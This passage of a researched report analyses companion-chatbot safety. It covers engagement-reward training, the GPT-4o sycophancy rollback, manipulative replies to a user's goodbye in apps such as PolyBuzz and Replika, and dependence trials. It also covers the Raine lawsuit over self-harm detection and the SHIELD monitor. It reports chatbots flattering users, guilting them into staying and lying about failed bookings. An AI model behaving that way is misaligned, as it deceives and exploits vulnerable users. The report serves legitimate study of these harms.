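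Average scores can hide this behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the total. Having a second model veto bad conversations worked better for therapy, but it backfired with a travel-booking chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings, which stopped lying and started talking customers out of their trips.

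The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often real users reward it. A thumbs-up also measures approval, whereas Chai's labels measured continued use, and users can keep chatting without approving of the conversation.

A milder version reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model responded sycophantically, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

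Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Managers launched the update on the basis of the automated tests and user feedback. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and it began a full rollback on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

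OpenAI caught the problem within days partly because the flattery was obvious. A companion chatbot that discouraged one user in fifty from seeing friends would be much harder to spot.

### What companions say when users leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave a conversation. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on the wellbeing app Flourish and 23% on the older Cleverbot, and did so more often after long chats.

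The researchers audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model posed as the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye. Two people checked each response for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") or role-played physical restraint.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
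|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no premium features to sell, so its rate of zero fits the idea that commercial pressure produces clingy companions. Chai fits less well, because it had a documented engagement reward but the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although its system may have changed since 2023. The audit recorded the apps' messages but could not establish whether a reward or romantic fiction led to them.

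Manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting longer. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Participants who got the "one more thing" hook stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages for those who got a polite farewell. Four other tactics also worked, but less well. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics, but enjoyment explained neither. Among participants who kept writing after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

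The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. But the participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar companion in a single session, and staying an extra minute and a half does not amount to dependence. Guilt had no effect on them, though it might work better on someone who had known the companion for a year.

In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting these messages from a companion app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the hook. A company that tracks only cancellations and complaints will probably remove the arm-grabbing message and keep the hook, which also keeps users in the chat longest.

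### Does using a companion make people dependent?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot use, varying whether the chatbot spoke and what the conversations were about, and found no significant effects of those assignments. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this finding cannot show whether heavier use caused those outcomes.

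In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the internal activity of its language model. The five versions ranged from cold and formal to acting eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

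Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but this lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. But their sadness at ending conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Those who had talked to a warm version were also more keen to seek AI companionship in future. This gives some support for g, the pull from dependence back to use in the small model, though the evidence is about intentions rather than hours of use.

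Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is not yet emotional dependence, because people can show it without continuing to go back despite harm. Four weeks with the warm versions had no detectable effect on mental or social health.

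Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and fell with the warmest, which many people seem to have found too warm. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models and estimated that the typical 2025 release was a little over halfway to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked. They warn that companies usually train on preferences from single conversations, where warm replies are most appealing.

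Neither trial randomly assigned how much people used a chatbot, so neither directly tests b, the dependence that each hour adds. Two others come closer because they compared chatbot use with something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

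The other trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), asked people to stop using AI and found that they became less lonely and socialised more. Loneliness fell most among those who had held a ChatGPT account longest, while daily hours of AI use made no difference to the effect. That would fit an effect that builds up slowly over months or years, although early adopters may differ from other people in many ways. The trial also covered AI use in general, and some of the benefit may have come from doing other things with the time.

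Three or four weeks is too short to distinguish the three users of the small model. So a null result over a month is good evidence against rapid harm to the average user, but weak evidence against slow harm or harm to a small group of susceptible people.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people, a pattern close to H-2. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the outcomes of the other 743 remain unknown. The study also did not randomly assign users to sustained companionship.

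### Loneliness as a cause

Lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion chatbot, so surveys would show heavy users to be lonelier even if the chatbots did them no harm. Following people over time reduces this problem but does not remove it. Someone whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot more in March and feel worse by June, even if the chatbot had no effect.

The companion's "I'm here" may even have helped, and for someone with nobody to ring at one in the morning, it may be the best reply available. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work by De Freitas as showing that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In that study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over one week. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with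 higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in Guangzhou, measured use and dependence separately. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human contacts. But among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers accounted for how often they used it. This supports treating dependence as distinct from heavy use. The survey was done at a single point in time, though, so loneliness could have led to dependence or dependence to loneliness.

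The evidence that companion chatbots help users is not much stronger than the evidence that they harm them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, calls their benefits for loneliness "emerging" at best. It reports that dependency has been documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much dependency companions cause across the population.

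Use and dependence may also each raise the other. They do in the small model, so a survey would find the two together whichever effect was stronger. To measure how strongly use raises dependence (b in the model), a trial would have to assign people to different amounts of companion use for many months. Researchers would have ethical doubts about running such a trial on the users of most concern.

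### Replika and Character.AI

Chai's published method doesn't show what the other two companies optimise for. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and that Replika and Character.AI both sold premium features. They argue that all of these reward longer use. The link is clearest for advertising. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and the three hours cost the company more in computing, so a subscription business mainly needs people to renew, which still gives it a reason to value users' attachment.

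The goodbye audit adds direct evidence of how the chatbots behave. The researchers created a new Replika profile for each conversation, so no earlier user had made those companions clingy, yet 31% of the replies were still manipulative. On Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random, so some of the 26.5% of replies that were manipulative there may reflect what character creators wrote rather than the company's training.

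None of this shows what either company rewards its models for. The families suing Character.AI allege that it designed the service to keep children engaged at the expense of their safety, but a chatbot's clingy goodbye does not prove that the company intended this. Replika made at least one major decision that suggests engagement was not its only aim, when it removed erotic roleplay from users who were attached to it.

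An analyst doing STPA can work around this gap because the method assumes the worst case. "The engagement reward selects against replies that send the user to other people" therefore belongs on the list of loss scenarios for any companion service, and the company can then show that its own reward does not do this. CAST, however, has to explain what actually happened. For either company, that would require the reward signals in use at the time, the A/B results that managers saw, and any measure of users' welfare that managers had alongside those results.

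## What the service does not sense about its users

Even a company that rewarded its chatbot for users' welfare would need a way to find out how they were doing. Chai's reward model took in about 200 words of text, which will rarely reveal that a user is 14, has stopped seeing friends, or talked about suicide last week.

For aircraft brakes, Leveson and Thomas start with a responsibility, work out the process model it requires, and then identify the signals that model needs. Applying the same steps to a companion service shows which signals it lacks. It mainly needs vulnerability signals, meaning information that reaches the service about a user's age, distress, dependence or isolation. The table applies the procedure to three of the safety constraints. Like the earlier tables, it is original to this report.

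| Responsibility | What the process model must include | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors out of sexual and romantic exchanges (SC-3) | Whether the user is under 18 | Stated age, documents, a selfie, remarks about school |
| Offer a route to human help in a crisis (SC-1) | Whether the user is at acute risk of suicide | Messages, images, changes over days or weeks |
| Limit the growth of reliance (SC-2) | Whether the user depends on the companion more than before | Hours of use, late-night use, failed attempts to stop |
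| Apply that limit when it matters (SC-2) | Whether the user's offline support is shrinking | Mentions of friends and family, answers to direct questions |

Feedback can be missing, inaccurate, late, or sent to the wrong place. In the house with one thermostat, there may be no thermometer, a lamp beneath the thermometer may make its reading wrong for the bedrooms, the thermometer may take hours to respond, or it may work perfectly but be wired to a display in the attic instead of to the boiler. The right fix depends on which fault a service has, since a more accurate thermometer would not help if its reading never reached the boiler.

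### Age

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika therefore had no signal of a user's age. If a service asks for a date of birth, a 13-year-old can enter an earlier year, and the process model then records an adult.

Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age. A service can inspect an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from what the user writes and when. Documents are hard for a child to fake, but requiring them means every adult must provide one too, and many would rather not link their identity to a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

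Estimating age from a selfie requires less from the user but is least useful near the age limit. If estimates are typically off by three years, a cut-off at 18 would admit many 16-year-olds. Raising it to 21 would stop most of them but would also turn away many 19-year-olds, who would need another way to prove their age. The drawback of inferring age from conversation is that the service must first let the child talk for a while.

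Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from using open-ended chat and check ages with its own model and outside tools. By 2026, then, a companion service could choose from several age signals better than a typed birthday.

Users also sometimes tell the chatbot their age. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they want mandatory age verification for ChatGPT, along with parental consent and controls for minors. But Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT's memory already recorded that Adam was 16. If so, verifying his age would have added little information, and the stored age was not connected to anything that would have changed how the service treated him.

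### Suicide risk, one message at a time

The standard sensor for suicide risk is a message classifier, a program that reads each message and estimates the probability that it belongs to a category such as self-harm. The company sets a threshold, and a message that scores above it can trigger a response. A lower threshold flags more people in danger, but also more people who are not, such as those quoting song lyrics.

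The measurements that Irvine and colleagues published for Chai in 2023 did not include users' emotional dependence. Character.AI added suicide-prevention features only after a lawsuit, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025).

The language model is a second sensor, because it has to detect a crisis in order to respond well. *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, April 2024) tested ten models on 16 questions about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and other conditions. Clinicians wrote the questions and judged the answers. The paper found that most of the models could cause harm in an emergency, and that some answers were too cautious while others were sycophantic.

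Tests that use single questions leave out how a crisis develops. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used 18 reported cases of serious harm to generate 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user's condition worsened in stages. Four models, including GPT-5, responded to the scenarios. Another model judged that 53% of the replies improved the user's situation, 10% made no difference and 37% made it worse. The 37% is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm real users, because every scenario came from a case that had gone badly. The judging model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so its ratings could not account for whether the user had mentioned suicide before.

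GPT-4o seems to handle self-harm less reliably in longer conversations. According to the Raines' complaint, it scored 100% on one of OpenAI's self-harm tests when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The company was still researching how to make its safeguards carry over when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

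Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Newer models have since replaced both. It is also somewhat unclear what a perfect score would mean, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

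### When a reading reaches nobody

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general chatbot, not a companion product, but the family's allegations are unusually detailed about what the service detected. The *First Amended Complaint* says that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message Adam sent and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint says flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It also says that he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved that he called it his "primary lifeline".

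The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have stopped one, redirected the user to help or sent messages to a human reviewer. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted books. On this account, the 377 flags would be correct but would have triggered no intervention. The family also says that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, which would be a wrong reading.

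OpenAI disputes this account. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's lawyers also argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

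Both sides' numbers could be right. If so, the chatbot would have taken the same safe action more than 100 times without effect, and the system would not have detected that it wasn't working. An automatic brake that repeatedly gives the Brake command needs a reading of the aircraft's speed to detect that the aircraft is not slowing down. The equivalent reading for the chatbot is whether the user ever contacted the people it recommended. A service could obtain it, imperfectly, by asking the user the next day.

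The flags also show why a threshold on single messages is a poor design. An alarm set at 90% confidence would have gone off about three times a month, whereas a weekly count of the weaker flags would have risen steeply over four months. The rise is easier to see in hindsight, and some users with the same rising count will have recovered.

The argument over what OpenAI owed its users has since widened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight US states filed against the company in October 2026.

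### Dependence and lost support

Companion services have always had some information relevant to dependence because their servers log every session. Chai used such logs to measure engagement in 2023, but they could also show that a user deleted the app twice and then returned at three in the morning. Hours of use alone are not enough to distinguish dependence from heavy use.

The best recent attempt to detect emotional dependence looks for it in what users write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Annotators checked 12,726 user messages for 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, a broader term than emotional dependence because it also covers warning signs. The study then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours in these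 messages, given up to five messages before and after each one for context.

The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. Six of the 14 behaviours show the range of scores.

| What the user does | Times found | Best F1 |
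|---|---|---|
| Claims that only the AI can meet their needs | 16 | 0.96 |
| Defers to the AI on emotional judgements | 87 | 0.93 |
| Seeks comfort from the AI itself | 178 | 0.78 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 0.70 |
| Says they have no need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for H-2, the hazard of growing reliance and shrinking support. Having no need to talk to others is the closest item on the list to a loss of offline support, and compulsive return is close to the definition of emotional dependence. Six examples are far too few to show that detectors cannot learn to spot these signs, but their rarity suggests that people seldom tell a chatbot about them, so text may be the wrong place to look.

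The company's session logs are a better source for compulsive return, but there is no equivalent log for offline support. The service can ask users about it ("Have you seen any friends this week?") and compare their answers over time. This method is crude, and some users will lie, but doctors do much the same. SC-2 depends on this signal, which the service doesn't have until it asks.

Late detection is harder to fix because dependence can take months to show, as in the small model of the loop. Even this study could show little about change over time, since the median history covered about two and a half hours among the 63 people whose records had usable timestamps.

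Role-play also makes emotional dependence harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of the original 155 transcripts because those consisted of storytelling, in which "I can't live without you" may be a line written for a character. A detector running on Character.AI could not exclude such conversations, and users occasionally mean what they write for a character.

Other detectors monitor the chatbot instead of the user. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a second, supervisory language model that reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either lets the reply through or adds a warning. SHIELD checks for five problems, including manipulating the user to prolong a chat and discouraging human relationships.

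Five chatbots gave 498 usable replies to 100 invented prompts, and a clinician judged 64 of the replies concerning. SHIELD caught 59% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Llama Guard 4, an existing safety model tested in the same role, caught none, which suggests that software built to find overtly harmful content may fail to detect clinginess.

SHIELD could catch the possessive reply from the earlier example, "She doesn't see you the way I do". It would probably pass "I'm here. What did she say, exactly?", which is unsafe only when the user is in crisis. Each test was a single exchange, so the results do not show whether SHIELD would detect a companion that became slightly more possessive each week.

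### Why most alarms are wrong

According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI documentation claims that the company's moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

Two other numbers are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and checks a million users in a week.

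| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alarm | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the alarms are right. In general, with p for the share of users at risk:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The second term in the denominator dominates because p is so small. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its detector to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem remains when a law requires detection.

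OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% may not hold for companion apps. Their users may be lonelier, and if the share at risk were ten times as high, 58% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI says these conversations are hard to detect and measure, and the estimate leaves out anyone who never mentions suicide.

A second check that kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones would leave 1,215 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, raising the share of true alarms to slightly more than half. But the service would then miss 285 people instead of 150. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two language models may well misread the same sarcastic message in the same way.

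The dependence detectors have the same difficulty, and their published scores conceal it. Nguyen and colleagues tested each one on a mixture with one real example for every four others, and they warn that the scores do not apply to ordinary conversation. Users claimed that only the AI could meet their needs 16 times in 12,726 messages, so each test of that detector had 16 real examples and 64 others. One false alarm per test would barely lower the F1. At the same rate across all the messages, it would produce about 200 false alarms for 16 real cases. (The true number would probably be lower, because the researchers had chosen half of the 64 to be confusing.)

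In SHIELD's test, 13% of the replies were concerning, and 63% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of replies were concerning in ordinary use, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

### What to do with an alarm that is probably wrong

An alarm with a 12% chance of being right is still valuable, because it identifies a group whose risk is about 80 times the average. That is enough to justify asking someone how they are, but not sending the police.

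Nguyen and colleagues propose that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. The least intrusive measures, such as a permanent link to a helpline, need no alarm. After a single alarm, the service can make changes the user barely notices, such as switching to a more careful model or no longer choosing replies by predicted engagement. OpenAI had begun switching to a more careful model when it detected acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

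The chatbot can also ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide and offer a helpline number. This would be briefly awkward for the 9,985 people flagged by mistake. But many of them will be having a difficult time, since such a detector rarely flags cheerful people, and some may be glad to be asked.

Human review, the next step up, is expensive. Reviewing 11,335 alarms at five minutes each would take about 945 hours, or the work of 24 full-time reviewers for every million weekly users. A service could halve that by reviewing only rising patterns, or alarms that persist after the chatbot has asked the user.

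Contacting someone else requires much stronger evidence, unless the user has agreed to it beforehand. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to let people add trusted contacts. This seems the most promising option for an adult who lives alone, because it adds a person the control structure otherwise lacks. Calling emergency services should be the last step, after a human has reviewed the case. In August 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). With nearly nine in ten alarms false, automatic referral would have sent officers to many people who were in no danger.

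Responses to dependence can be gentler still. In the donated conversations, 63% contained at least one of the 14 behaviours but only 10.5% contained visible harm. If any single behaviour had triggered an alarm, at most one in six of the flagged conversations would have contained visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest waiting for behaviours to recur and then matching the response to them. For instance, if someone keeps asking the companion to judge their relationships, it could ask what they think before it answers.

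In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, founder Alison Darcy describes how the mental health chatbot Woebot connected its detector of worrying language to people who could act. When Woebot detected such language, it repeated that it was not a crisis service and directed the user to human help. Staff reviewed and labelled transcripts to measure how many cases the detector missed and how many it flagged wrongly. A head of monitoring passed reports to a safety committee chaired by an outside physician. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events, though it could count only the events it learned of. Darcy warns that this process was slow and costly enough to tempt other companies to behave as if they were unregulated.

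### The privacy objection

People tell companion chatbots things that they tell nobody else, and a service that scores those messages for signs of vulnerability is conducting surveillance, even if the purpose is to help them. The company's computers already process every message in order to answer it, but that requires the message only for a moment. Tracking someone's dependence over six months creates a new and very sensitive record.

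The worst use of such a record would be commercial. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn which users would reward harmful encouragement, and a dependence score would identify them from the start. Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same danger, and recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users about the collection and giving them control over it. The service could keep weekly counts instead of text, delete them after a few months, and bar its training and marketing teams from seeing them. With those limits, the case for monitoring suicide risk is strong. The case for monitoring dependence is weaker, since the detectors are less proven and the harm is usually less urgent, so asking for the user's consent first seems reasonable.

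Monitoring what users say doesn't help if they stop saying how they feel. A user who learns that certain words bring a canned warning will avoid those words, so the service's response to one message affects how accurately it can read the next. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine disguised his intentions would be an example, if it is correct.

### The harm done by clumsy refusals

Refusing to talk is the simplest response to an alarm. The *First Amended Complaint* says that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. New guidelines required it to give users space to feel heard, suggest support, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that this change put engagement ahead of safety, and they want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm.

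A serious argument against ending the conversation is that abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress, as they did in earlier work cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026). Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a closed chat window as confirmation that nobody wants to hear about it. Under SC-1, ending the conversation is safe only if the user leaves it with a route to human help.

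The two positions are closer than they look, because a chatbot can refuse to give information without ending the conversation. It can decline to discuss methods every time, however the user frames the request, and still ask whether the person is safe and help them reach someone. It must not carry on as though nothing had happened.

A sensible referral can still fail if the user cannot act on it. In the donated conversations, one woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and she told it that she was beginning to hate herself and could not afford one. A service that counted referrals would have recorded this as a success. She might have been able to contact a free helpline or a friend instead.

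Tone matters too, especially with a companion the user has known for months. A man told Replika about his wife's affair and was furious when it replied by asking his name. A safety script that suddenly replaces a familiar voice could have the same effect on someone in a worse state. For a user who depends on the companion, this is the kind of abrupt change SC-4 forbids, so a safeguard against one hazard can cause another.

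## Withdrawing a companion after users have become attached

In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika. The removal could protect children from sexual exchanges (H-3), but it also took away part of a relationship that some adults relied on (H-4).

### From selling romance to removing it

Basic conversation on Replika was free. Subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, and could make their companion a partner or spouse. Paying also unlocked erotic features, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, which was written before those features were removed. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Replika had about 2 million users, 250,000 of them subscribers, according to Tong's March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your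 AI chatbot stops loving you back?*

People who ran Replika disagree about how much sex mattered to the business. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, was running another chatbot company when he told Reuters that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that Replika emphasised them once it saw they could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied luring users with promises of sex, saying that the company had never promised adult content and that customers had found their own way to unfiltered conversations. But she acknowledged that it had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures during an experiment in which companions sent users "hot selfies". She did not consider the pictures sexual, because the companions were not fully naked. The adverts make it hard to believe that users found this side of the product entirely on their own.

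On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) relied on tests by journalists, app store reviews that complained of sexual content, and the authority's own check of the sign-up process. The authority found that Replika had no age check and did not block users even when they said they were underage. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms allowed users as young as 13 with a parent's permission.

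The order covered only Italy and did not require Luka to remove any feature. Luka blocked access from Italy, as required, but also removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that had always engaged in it now replied with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

Kuyda told Reuters that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and draw the line at "PG-13 romance". Yet the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka listed its new limits on sexual conversations among its responses to the order. The letter is weak evidence of motive, since a company asking a regulator to lift an order has reason to present every safety measure as compliance. The timing suggests a connection, but the public record does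 not establish one.

On 24 March, six days after Reuters published Kuyda's statement that Replika no longer allowed adult content, Luka let users who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions, including erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on condition that Luka added age gates and met other requirements. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, according to its *AI* press release, for breaches that included poor transparency and inadequate age checks. The Garante found that a child could still pass the gate with a false date of birth and later correct it in the profile without losing access. Luka appealed, and the case was still pending when the Garante published its decision.

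### How close users were

Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and "married" her in the app. After the removal he called her "a shell of her former self". He sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He found it hard to tell anyone that he was grieving. He later met a woman online who was mourning her own chatbot, and they began to role-play together.

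De Freitas and colleagues tried to find out how common such feelings were. (*Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, according to Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.)

In the first survey, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, on closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored above a close friend on all three, and only the family member scored higher. However, these users were unusual in that they had volunteered from forums for Replika enthusiasts and felt about as close to their human colleagues as to the apps and brands they used.

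The second survey asked 120 users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Expected disappointment was about the same for Replika as for a favourite app or car. So users expected losing Replika to feel different from losing a useful product. But they were predicting their feelings, and Kuyda had helped recruit them through the company's official channels.

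Both surveys measured attachment, not emotional dependence.

### What 12,793 Reddit posts show

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happened after the removal by collecting 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. A language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers compared posts from before and after 3 February.

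| Average per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |

Negative posts rose sixfold, from 23 to 141 a day, but total posts also rose fourfold, to 374 a day. If the share of negative posts had stayed the same, about 92 of those 374 would have been negative. More than half of the increase in negative posts could therefore reflect the extra traffic alone.

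Measuring the share of posts that were negative removes this effect. Calculated from the daily averages in the table, that share rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers instead averaged the share for each day, so that busy days counted no more than quiet ones, and found a rise of 11 percentage points. For nearly a month, the share was higher on almost every day than it had been before the removal.

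Two comparisons make it less likely that the forums would have become more negative anyway. The negative share fell by one percentage point around the same date in 2022, and by four around an update called Ask Replika in June 2023. But neither comparison separates the effect of the removal from that of the Italian order, because news of both broke at almost the same time. Some of the anger may have come from users in Italy who had lost the whole service.

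The share is also ambiguous, because it can rise when the same people become unhappier or when unhappy people start posting for the first time. The 3,784 posters equal about one in 530 of Replika's users. Users who weren't much bothered had little reason to post, and any who were too distressed to post are also missing. A Reddit sample cannot establish how many users suffered, how badly, or whether those who did had been dependent.

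Posts that mentioned mental health concerns rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, but 32 of those blamed changes in the writer's Replika. Posts that mentioned refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Many people were angry customers, and some were distressed enough that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

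### Why losing one feature felt like losing the companion

Luka had nominally removed only one of the product's many features, and had kept the companion's name, face and shared history with the user.

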